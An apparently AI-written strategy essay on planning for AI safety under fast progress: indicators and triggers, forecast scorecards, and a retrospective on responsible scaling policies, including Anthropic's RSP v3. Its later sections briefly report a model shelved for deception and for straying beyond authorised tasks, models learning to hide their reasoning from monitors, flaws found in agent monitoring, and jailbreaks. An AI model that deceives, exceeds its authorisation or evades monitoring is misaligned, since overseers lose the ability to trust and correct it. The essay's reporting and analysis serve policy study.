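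The most important recent evidence on the speed of progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

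The foundation might track these six parameters:

| Parameter | Indicator | Source from late 2026 | Action that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | How fast models improve across many tests, including unreleased models | METR: about twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Whether to build the school |
| Automation of AI research | How much AI speeds up overall progress | Lifland and colleagues: 1.7 times | When to finish the emergency agreement |
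| Gaps between developers | Months until a rival matches the leader's best model | Lorica: the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included | How many companies have to be in the first round of inspections |
| Difficulty of alignment | Whether outside reviewers can rule out dangerous misalignment | Jurkovic and colleagues: not with confidence | How long a halt the treaty should allow for |
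| Political will | Whether AI bills get through committee | Stanton: Democratic leaders want an AI bill | Whether to send lawyers to Washington |
| US–China relations | Whether technical experts from both sides are meeting | The two governments' accounts of their talks | Whether to draft for both countries or start with others |

Some of these indicators are much better than others. The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals or that it was behind and has been catching up, so the foundation would need to compare the companies' best models directly. Talk is also a weak sign of political will. The AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee in September, but a senator risks very little by inviting a witness. A vote for a bill that donors oppose would be better evidence.

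Indicators can also stop working. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says that by July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale for the length of software tasks AI can complete. METR hadn't been able to design standard tasks that were hard enough. A planner who relies on a test should choose its replacement while models are still failing much of it.

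### Signposts, triggers and prepared responses

Dynamic adaptive planning is a way to start on a plan that will probably have to change. It comes from the same field as robust decision making and works well with it, because searching for the futures in which a plan fails also shows the planner what to watch for. She lists the conditions her plan needs. For each one, she picks a signpost to monitor, sets the trigger for a response, and prepares that response. Then she starts work and assigns someone to watch the signposts.

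| Condition | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry supports the treaty | Who comes to the monthly drafting meeting | Nobody from the ministry comes twice in a row | Move the lawyers to another ministry where the former inspectors have contacts |
| The network tap works | Tests at full network speed | It still misses traffic in March 2027 | Add resident inspectors with paper records to the treaty |
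| No government is ready to sign yet | Public statements by leaders | One of them proposes inspections | Send that government a complete draft within two days |
| There is time for a treaty | The AI-driven speed-up of research | 1.75 times | Stop recruiting for the school and finish the emergency agreement |

A response may protect the plan, change part of it, take advantage of good news or lead to a full review of the plan. Most responses take work in advance. The former inspectors have to keep up friendships in a ministry they may never need, and the lawyers have to write a complete draft before anyone has asked for one.

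The trigger of 1.75 allows for delay. Suppose the emergency agreement would come too late once AI makes research go four times as fast. The staff need nine months to finish and promote it, and estimates of the speed-up come out three months late, so the trigger has to come a year before the danger point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of coding by taking the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtracting 1, and extrapolating from how fast the remainder doubles. The foundation can do something similar, starting from the remainder of 3 that a fourfold speed-up leaves. If the remainder doubles every six months, it will be 0.75 a year earlier, which gives a trigger of 1.75. The November estimate of 1.7 is just below that. If the remainder doubles every four months, the trigger should have been about 1.4, and the foundation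 is already late.

### False alarms and secrets

Setting triggers early will cause some false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is about to speed up enormously. The indicator crosses the trigger 90% of the time if a speedup is coming, and 20% of the time if it isn't. When the indicator crosses, the chance that a speedup is coming is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one in three.

The foundation may still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If failing to change plans in time would be five times as bad as changing them needlessly, it should act whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, it should wait until the chance passes 50%. It can also respond in stages, finishing the draft at the first alarm and cancelling the school only if a second source confirms the alarm. The draft will be useful even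 if the alarm was false, but teachers who have taken other jobs are hard to rehire.

Companies keep many of the most important facts secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A planner waiting for a factor of 2 would have read the public version and done nothing. She would have learned more from the estimate itself than from whether it was above or below 2.

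People who see only released models can also miss a trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model came out, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. An easier step is to ask for better indicators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

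The foundation cannot subpoena anyone, but it can follow things that are harder to hide, such as revenue and chip purchases, and ask evaluators with inside access to say publicly whether a company has passed an agreed threshold. If a company stops publishing a figure, the foundation can treat that as a weak warning, though the company may only be hiding the figure from competitors. A government running a secret project might hide everything until the last week. In that case no trigger would come in time, so the emergency agreement would have to be ready beforehand.

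Experts with access may still disagree about whether a vague threshold has been passed. METR's reviewers went no further than "plausible" on Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). Each of the foundation's triggers should include a number, a source for it and the name of the person who decides.

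### How recent forecasts have done

The dates and trigger values in a plan usually come from forecasts. Over the past 18 months, most forecasts have underestimated AI progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

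| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
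| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd scored his own forecasts as well as other people's, and he had been more bullish than most. He and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

A much smaller scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), seems to suggest the opposite. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site chooses the loudest predictions it can find, and three of the four failures came from heads of AI companies (Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman), which fits Todd's finding that company leaders were the optimistic ones.

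The AI Futures Project's November update is another case of forecasters finding that they had underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate influenced the update most. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if AI is responsible for about 80% of a doubling in pace, it is speeding up progress by 1.7 times (2^0.8 is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will likely arrive in 2027. Most of their simpler methods, such as extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI already does, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

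The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on data from the same company. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Wiblin had warned in July that coding is only part of AI research, and that AI could take many years longer to master the messier parts. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and couldn't determine why their model had been wrong. Still, they had chosen their signpost in advance. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter who seems to be one of the forecasters said that measurements of how much AI speeds up coders would improve on their existing method. The group adopted such measurements in August, so it already had a reason to use METR's figure when it arrived.

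### Setting triggers when forecasts run slow

If forecasts have consistently predicted slower progress than occurred, a planner should set her triggers earlier than the forecasts suggest, and tie them to measurements where she can. Suppose the foundation had decided in August 2025 to review the school once AI scored 90% on FrontierMath. The review would have happened by September 2026, whereas a review scheduled for 2029 on the basis of Todd's forecast would have been more than two years late.

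Todd also blames his errors on reading growth curves wrongly. Early in a test's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has just doubled from 1% to 2% in four months, and the trigger is 20%. Someone who expects another percentage point every four months will think she has six years. If the score keeps doubling, she has about 13 months. (Scores can't keep doubling near the top of the scale.)

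This correction is easy to overdo. Many of the forecasts were wrong because nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so a hundred of these errors are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Forecasters have also adjusted. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected for this error at the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project has just moved its dates earlier. Moving its November forecast another year earlier would correct for the same error twice. A trigger based on unemployment may not need to move, because forecasters were right to expect little change in unemployment so far.

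### A call to start again, two years on

In early 2025, one writer argued that recent events had made many AI governance strategies obsolete. Forecasters expected advanced AI sooner than before, Donald Trump had returned to office, and companies had found that models gave better answers if they ran for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had copied that technique cheaply. American companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and seemed likely to keep more of their best models to themselves.

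The writer's judgments about speed and secrecy held up well. The post advised people to give less weight to plans that needed several years of work, and predicted that outsiders would know less about what companies had built. By late 2026 METR needed special access to find out how fast Anthropic was moving, and could publish only part of what it learned. The post also said that rules should cover models that companies use only internally, and Amodei's proposed limit on using AI to improve AI would cover such models.

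The political judgments have not held up as well. The writer thought that strict national AI safety legislation and appeals to the American left had become less likely to work, at least in the near term. Less than two years later, the head of a leading AI company was asking Congress for binding rules, and Democrats were about to control both houses. Congress has yet to pass such a law, so the writer may still prove right about legislation. The writer also allowed for a political shift, giving Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House and a 20% chance of winning the Senate, and warned against alienating them.

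One reader disputed the advice to work inside AI companies, saying that researchers there were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside. The writer became slightly less hopeful about controlling chips because DeepSeek had achieved so much with so few of them. That change of view seems premature, since Plan A and MIRI's proposals still depend on knowing where the chips are.

The post listed tentative implications under each event, so a reader can still tell which advice depended on which fact. The foundation could do the same in its own plan. It should also check its political signposts more often than its technical ones, and be reluctant to damage its relationship with a party that is out of power.

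### Changing plans too often

A planner who had followed AI forecasts since mid-2025 would have seen the predicted dates move later and then earlier again. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reported that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster, and he lowered his chance of AI research being fully automated before 2028. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was going at roughly 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a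 company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

If the foundation had switched from its emergency agreement to the school in August 2025 and back in April 2026, and each switch had taken six months of hiring and planning, it would have done two months of useful work in the 14 months to October 2026.

Expectations about when AGI would arrive changed more than the technology did. Wiblin was finishing a video about why people expected AGI later when opinion shifted toward an earlier date. Yet the measure he trusts most, an index that combines 40 benchmarks, had shown AI advancing two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and still did in July 2026. Someone who followed the index instead of opinion would have had less reason to change plans in either direction.

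The foundation can include the value lost by switching in its calculation. The school is worth 1 + 9p and the emergency agreement is worth 4. If switching loses 0.9, a foundation building the school should change only if 4 − 0.9 is more than 1 + 9p, which means p is below about 23%. A foundation working on the agreement should change only if p is above about 43%. Between those figures, it should continue its current project. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure for p, 35%, falls in this range, while its highest, 65%, would justify moving from the agreement to the school.

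The director could review the forecasts every three months and change the plan between reviews only if an indicator crosses one of her triggers. At each review, she should write down her estimate of p before she reads anyone else's. If her estimate jumps from 30% to 60% and back within a year, she is probably overreacting to the news, and should work out what she keeps changing her mind about before she moves staff.

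## A plan from 2024 judged by what happened

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of three short posts, looks back at the plan that many people in AI safety were following in mid-2024 and checks which of its conditions held. The researcher who wrote the series had helped write the post in which METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced responsible scaling policies, which the plan relied on. The posts are quick recollections by someone who took part, so they may make the plan sound tidier than it was.

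### The three steps

1. **Buy time.** AI companies would promise to stop at certain signs of danger unless they had strong enough safeguards. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get so far ahead that it could spend many months of its lead on safety.
2. **Get useful research from AI.** The AI had to be powerful, but not too powerful. Methods for controlling it could be makeshift, as long as they worked on models that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity.
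3. **Turn that research into solutions,** both technical and political, that would make superintelligence go well.

The plan rested on four assumptions. The first was that nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for limits that took effect only when danger appeared. The second was that people had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. The third was that makeshift methods would get good work out of fairly weak models, and the fourth was that people could describe the problems precisely enough for AI to work on them.

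Supporters put a lot of talent into Anthropic, as a place to do research, pioneer conditional promises and gain influence over the industry. Others built tests of dangerous capabilities, because a promise to stop at a sign of danger is useless if nobody can detect the sign. A third group developed ways to align or control existing models. Some also explored approaches that were not yet feasible, such as working out a network's complete mechanism, in the hope that AI could do most of the labour later. The author thinks people largely carried out the plan, so poor execution doesn't explain its disappointments.

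### How a responsible scaling policy was meant to work

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, and METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week later. According to the post, a company should state what its safeguards are, which test results would mean they were no longer enough, and how it will test. It should also state what it will do if a model crosses that limit, and how outsiders can check that it keeps these commitments.

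Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company then needs restrictions that stop users from getting that help, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model, since a thief could remove the restrictions. Until the restrictions work, the company can't let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If its security is too weak, it has to lock up the model as well as it can and stop developing similar models until its security improves.

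The policy was meant to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who thought catastrophe was close could support it because they expected it to stop the company soon, and those who thought the worry premature could support it because they expected it never would. METR added that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

An escape clause also allowed a company to carry on if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. In a paragraph revised a month after publication, METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

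Anthropic presented its promise more firmly. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

### What the third version changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that commitment. The table draws on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI.

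| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short | The company pauses, unless competitors lack equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause. If the company goes ahead, it explains why in a public report |
| Security against theft by states | The company's own commitment at higher levels of capability | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | The company must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No longer a threshold. The next one is AI that could fit two years of progress into one |
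| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. Its main argument for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

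Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which he thought would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that models had crossed the junior-researcher threshold, and the company removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for a new policy for a year.

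Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" that the plan had not allowed for. If the evidence fits any risk between 0.1% and 10%, for example, a company can't honestly say that the risk is below 1%, so its policy requires it to act. But it can't convince a senator that the risk is high either. Anthropic was in this position after May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave little help with certain weapons. More than nine months and one large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A warning given in the grey zone may persuade nobody, and Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone today would look deluded.

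Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option, though they worry other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, as Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

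### The assumptions against events

The author wrote in April, and a good deal has happened since.

| Assumption | By April 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments will accept conditional limits | Most companies' policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own | Company leaders called for a slowdown, six companies agreed to outside audits, and OpenAI held back a model |
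| Alignment needs AI's help | The more ambitious research programmes had not paid off in a big way | AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by an estimated 1.7 times |
| Makeshift methods will work on fairly weak models | They worked better than some expected | Models are becoming harder to monitor |
| People can specify the problems for AI | This part of the plan got the least work | AI has proved famous theorems, where a computer can check the answer |

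The first assumption had failed most clearly by April. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies were less strict than Anthropic's about when a company could keep a model in use. Many other policies did not mention withdrawing a model. The author also thought it plausible that Elon Musk's xAI had already violated its own policy.

The assumption looks better now. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed him. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies'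 internal controls aren't due until a month later, so nobody knows yet how demanding the audits will be. The accord is also voluntary, and the earlier promises failed because they were voluntary.

OpenAI's decision came closer to the outcome hoped for in the plan. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed a product and did not pause development.

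The model was stopped because of its bad behaviour, whereas METR's post had concentrated on dangerous abilities. In April, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because the model was skilled at exploiting weaknesses in software. Two months earlier, the company had removed references to cyber operations from its policy. So companies did sometimes hold back, but over dangers that their lists of triggers had left out or treated as secondary.

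In the retrospective, the third assumption held up better than expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly, at least without much prompting, and their written reasoning was honest enough to help people monitor them. No one had seen a model deliberately sabotage its developer's work. But the UK AI Security Institute has since reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. According to METR, one of its staff also spent three weeks in March testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

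One reader questioned whether well-behaved models were good news. If models had begun to scheme while still weak, Anthropic could have published the evidence, and that might have done more to bring about a slowdown than any argument. This is a fair point about politics, but wishing for worse models would be odd, because the second step of the plan needs models that do honest work.

*Have we already lost?* gives two reasons for optimism that did not depend on the plan. The first is that the American public is very sceptical of AI, mostly because of jobs and electricity use. One reader doubted that such vague hostility would produce laws that reduce the risk of extinction. The second is a prediction that European governments will be readier to defy the United States after the dispute over Greenland. Another reader asked what Europe could do, then suggested that the Netherlands could refuse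 to supply the Dutch equipment Taiwan uses to make the most advanced chips.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks they partly achieved these goals. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

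Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, the company had to build filters into its products, keep them cheap, deal with annoyed customers and persuade partners to run the same filters. This required work from many departments that had other priorities. Karnofsky believes it would not have happened without a public goal that everyone in the company knew about. He is less sure that it deserved so much effort. A critic replying to him estimated that someone could still jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours, which is a small obstacle for someone serious about building a weapon.

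The effect on policy is easier to see. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In a later exchange, Karnofsky argued that campaigns for an immediate pause have achieved nothing comparable. The critic answered that far more talent had gone into testing and conditional promises than into asking governments for direct measures, such as making companies liable for harm or stopping the construction of data centres. Karnofsky thought this unfair because it compared one narrow proposal with a whole range of them. Neither could say what the same people would have achieved by lobbying instead.

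His account of the original goals is more doubtful. The METR post partly supports him, since it contains the escape clause and presents the policies as practice for regulation. But it also says that "we should expect to halt AI development" if accurate tests find dangerous capabilities, and the retrospective's author, who helped write the post, remembers this as the vision. An Anthropic researcher defended the policies in 2023 under the title *RSPs are pauses done right*. The critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression.

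The policies did useful things, but they have caused little of the delay that the 2024 plan needed from them. The identifiable delays, including OpenAI's shelved release and the short waits that Anthropic adopted this autumn, add up to weeks and came from decisions made in 2026 under different pressures.

### Whose plan it was

One reader objected that the retrospective described the plan of the people around a research centre called Constellation, not of the whole field. The reader said that Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into keeping other plans possible. MIRI never relied on companies' promises. The failures are therefore evidence against one popular approach.

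It is hard to establish how popular these policies were. The critic who debated Karnofsky first claimed that most of the field's efforts in 2024 and 2025 had gone into them, or at least took their priorities from them. Karnofsky said this didn't sound remotely right, because most of Anthropic's safety work would have made sense without its policy. The critic then lowered the estimate to perhaps 15–20% of the work at Anthropic. If Anthropic employs about half the field's talent, as the critic believes, that is 7.5–10% of the field's work, which is a large share for one idea but far from most of it. This figure leaves out METR and the teams at other companies.

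The author also worries that AI safety no longer exists independently of Anthropic. In 2024 the company employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation. The author judges that by 2026 it employed a clear majority, weighted by skill. If Anthropic is wrong about a central question, or profit biases its thinking, much of the field will be wrong with it.

One reader called this an exaggeration, since many organisations do not belong to Anthropic, and suggested the real complaint might be that too many of them are too friendly to it. Another took it to mean that only Anthropic and its close partners can still affect events, and thought this plausible for technical research but false for policy and public opinion. Technical researchers outside the companies are at a disadvantage, because the most worrying behaviour often doesn't appear in small models, and companies may have already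 made the same discoveries without publishing them.

Concentration was also partly a result of success. In 2024 many people doubted that Anthropic could keep up with richer rivals, but by 2026 its models were among the best, so the plan had the careful company at the frontier that it needed. However, the plan didn't specify what Anthropic would have to do for supporters to stop sending it their best people.

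### Bad planning or bad luck

A plan's failure is weak evidence about its quality. Suppose a good plan has a 40% chance of working and a poor one 10%. Someone who thought a plan was equally likely to be good or poor, and then saw it fail, should raise her estimate that it was poor only from 50% to 60%. She will learn more by asking what a careful planner could have known in mid-2024.

Such a planner could have known that the promises might not hold. METR had already called voluntary commitments insufficient. elifland's 2023 index page *Responsible Scaling Policies* lists a post called "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". The critic had repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company would not meet the policy's future standard of security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky had also thought that standard out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He expected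 companies to push back on impossible demands or work something out later. This was a planning error, because the demand would apply just when nobody could meet it.

The election was closer to bad luck, but not entirely. The author decided on the night of 5 November 2024 that AI governance had just become much harder, and the new administration did revoke or oppose several measures the author had welcomed. Nobody could know the result in advance, but Trump had a good chance of winning all through that summer, so a plan that relied on political will needed a second version for that outcome.

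Fast progress hurt the first step, because companies had less time to build safeguards, but it also brought forward the useful AI that the second step needed. The disappointing research programmes were unlikely to succeed from the start. If four of them each had an independent 15% chance of a breakthrough, there was about a 52% chance that all four would fail. Supporting them may still have been sensible.

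The worst omission was that nobody seems to have set signposts for the first step. Several warnings were public long before February 2026.

| Warning | Date | A response the planners could have prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reports that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities | October 2024 | Agree on what a company must do when a result is unclear |
| Anthropic widens its escape clause to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards | October 2024 | Stop counting on a pause by one company, and move people to work on binding law |
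| A government hostile to AI safety wins office | November 2024 | Shift effort to state legislatures and other countries |
| Anthropic excludes more kinds of insider theft from its security standard, in the month the standard takes effect | May 2025 | Ask in public which other requirements the company expects to change |

Anthropic called the last change minor, and it may have been. But relaxing a requirement as it comes due is evidence of how a company will treat harder ones. A planner who took either change as a trigger would have acted nine to sixteen months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

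Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and he may publish a version. Other people can't plan around it until he does.

### Why the third step got the least work

The author says that the third step, turning AI's help into solutions, got the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it". The first two steps probably got more because companies needed tests to carry out their policies and wanted models that behaved. Those steps also suited the people available, whose skills were mostly in machine learning. The third step had no similar demand and no obvious employer, and it would only matter if the first two worked.

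Even if AI will soon make researchers three times as productive, leaving the hard thinking until then can waste much of the gain, because somebody has to decide what to ask for. Suppose a company gains six months in which AI triples its researchers' output. They get 18 months' worth of work if they start with a list of well-defined problems, but only nine if they spend the first three months drawing it up.

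A good list needs problems whose answers people can check. AI's greatest successes of 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof that no human has read. Nobody can check an answer to "Find out whether this model is trustworthy" that way. The UK AI Security Institute's work on debate suggests a better kind of problem. Researchers could ask an AI to construct a dishonest argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute in the time allowed. They would choose a question whose answer they already knew, so that they could recognise such an argument, and a single example would show that the debate method has a flaw.

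The political half needs the same preparation, because an AI can draft a treaty in an afternoon but finding an official who wants one takes much longer.

This work is now urgent. The plan depended on the arrival of models that double or triple researchers' productivity. Overall progress at Anthropic has sped up by an estimated factor of 1.7. That is a different measure from researchers' productivity, but it suggests that such models have arrived or soon will.

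## Whether planning skill can be measured and learned

People who plan for AI safety rarely find out whether they are good at it. A plan can take five years to work or fail, nobody gets to try it twice, and an election can make a good plan fail. Suppose a good planner's plans work 40% of the time and a poor planner's 10%, and each completes six in a career. The poor planner still has a 47% chance of at least one success. Most of the evidence about planning methods therefore comes from fields where results arrive sooner, such as business, coursework and intelligence analysis, and in most of the experiments nobody was trying to make the plan fail.

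### Organisations that plan

In *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, George, Walker and Monster (2019) pooled 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average study covered 278 organisations. They defined strategic planning as analysing an organisation and its surroundings, then setting goals and plans. The correlation between planning and performance was 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271). Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in planning are associated with roughly 5% of the variation in performance.

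This is probably an overestimate. In most of the studies, the same people reported on both planning and results in the same survey, and a director who is proud of her organisation may rate both highly. Correlations were about 0.16 lower in studies that used several sources of data. One of two statistical tests also suggested that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The correlation could also arise because successful organisations can afford planning departments, although George and colleagues write of planning's "impact".

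A larger analysis, Hamann, Halw and Guenther's *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), reached a similar result from 183 samples, 84 of which no earlier meta-analysis had included. According to TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), the correlation between planning and performance was stable over time and across types of planning, but manufacturing firms benefited more than others. *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes the results of individual studies as mixed and inconsistent, as one would expect if the average effect is modest and depends on the organisation.

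A foundation has some reason to plan formally, but there is much less evidence about planning for a whole field. George and colleagues found no studies of several organisations planning together. They also found that planning was less strongly related to performance when it involved many stakeholders, which is mild evidence against the hope that wide consultation will improve a strategy. The relation was strongest when performance meant achieving the organisation's own goals. In AI safety, however, it is often unclear whether achieving a goal would help, and an organisation can be very effective at pursuing a harmful one.

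### Planning in reverse order

Experiments on individuals can show causes more clearly, because researchers randomly assign each person a method. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) asked people to list the steps of a task from last to first, from first to last, or in any order, and then to say when they expected to finish. The table gives the average time left before the deadline.

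| People | Task | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 students | Getting ready for an imagined date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 136 students | Writing an imagined 12-page paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 147 students | A real project of their own | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 187 people recruited online | A real project of their own | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

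In all four experiments, backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline. Wiese and colleagues put the pooled effect at 0.39 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Their table of effect sizes seems to contain a copying error, because the figures for the first and last experiments are identical on five of its six measures and almost identical on the sixth. However, the pooled effect on expected finishing time is probably about right, because the averages from the last experiment give an effect of about 0.35, almost exactly the figure in the table.

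Only the last experiment checked when people finished. Among the 125 who had finished by the follow-up two weeks later, backward planners were too optimistic by 0.18 days, forward planners by 1.93 and people without instructions by 1.21. Backward planners' advantage over the uninstructed group is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups made similar predictions, of finishing 2.82 and 3.00 days early. Most of the difference in accuracy arose because the backward planners finished sooner, and the groups' finishing times did not differ significantly. The comparison also leaves out everyone who hadn't finished, whose predictions may have been the worst.

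Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* that people who planned backward from a goal were more motivated, felt less time pressure, were more hopeful of reaching the goal and performed better than people who planned forward. CareerBeacon reports that students in the five studies planned for things like exams and job interviews, and that the order of planning made no difference for simple goals. The researchers suggest that planning backward helps people see the necessary tasks more clearly, especially when a goal is complex to plan.

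A later test only partly supports the earlier findings on backward planning. In *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) had people plan an event one month or six months away. Backward planning again made them more hopeful and reduced the pressure they felt, particularly when the event was six months away. But it did not make their plans clearer, and people found forward planning easier.

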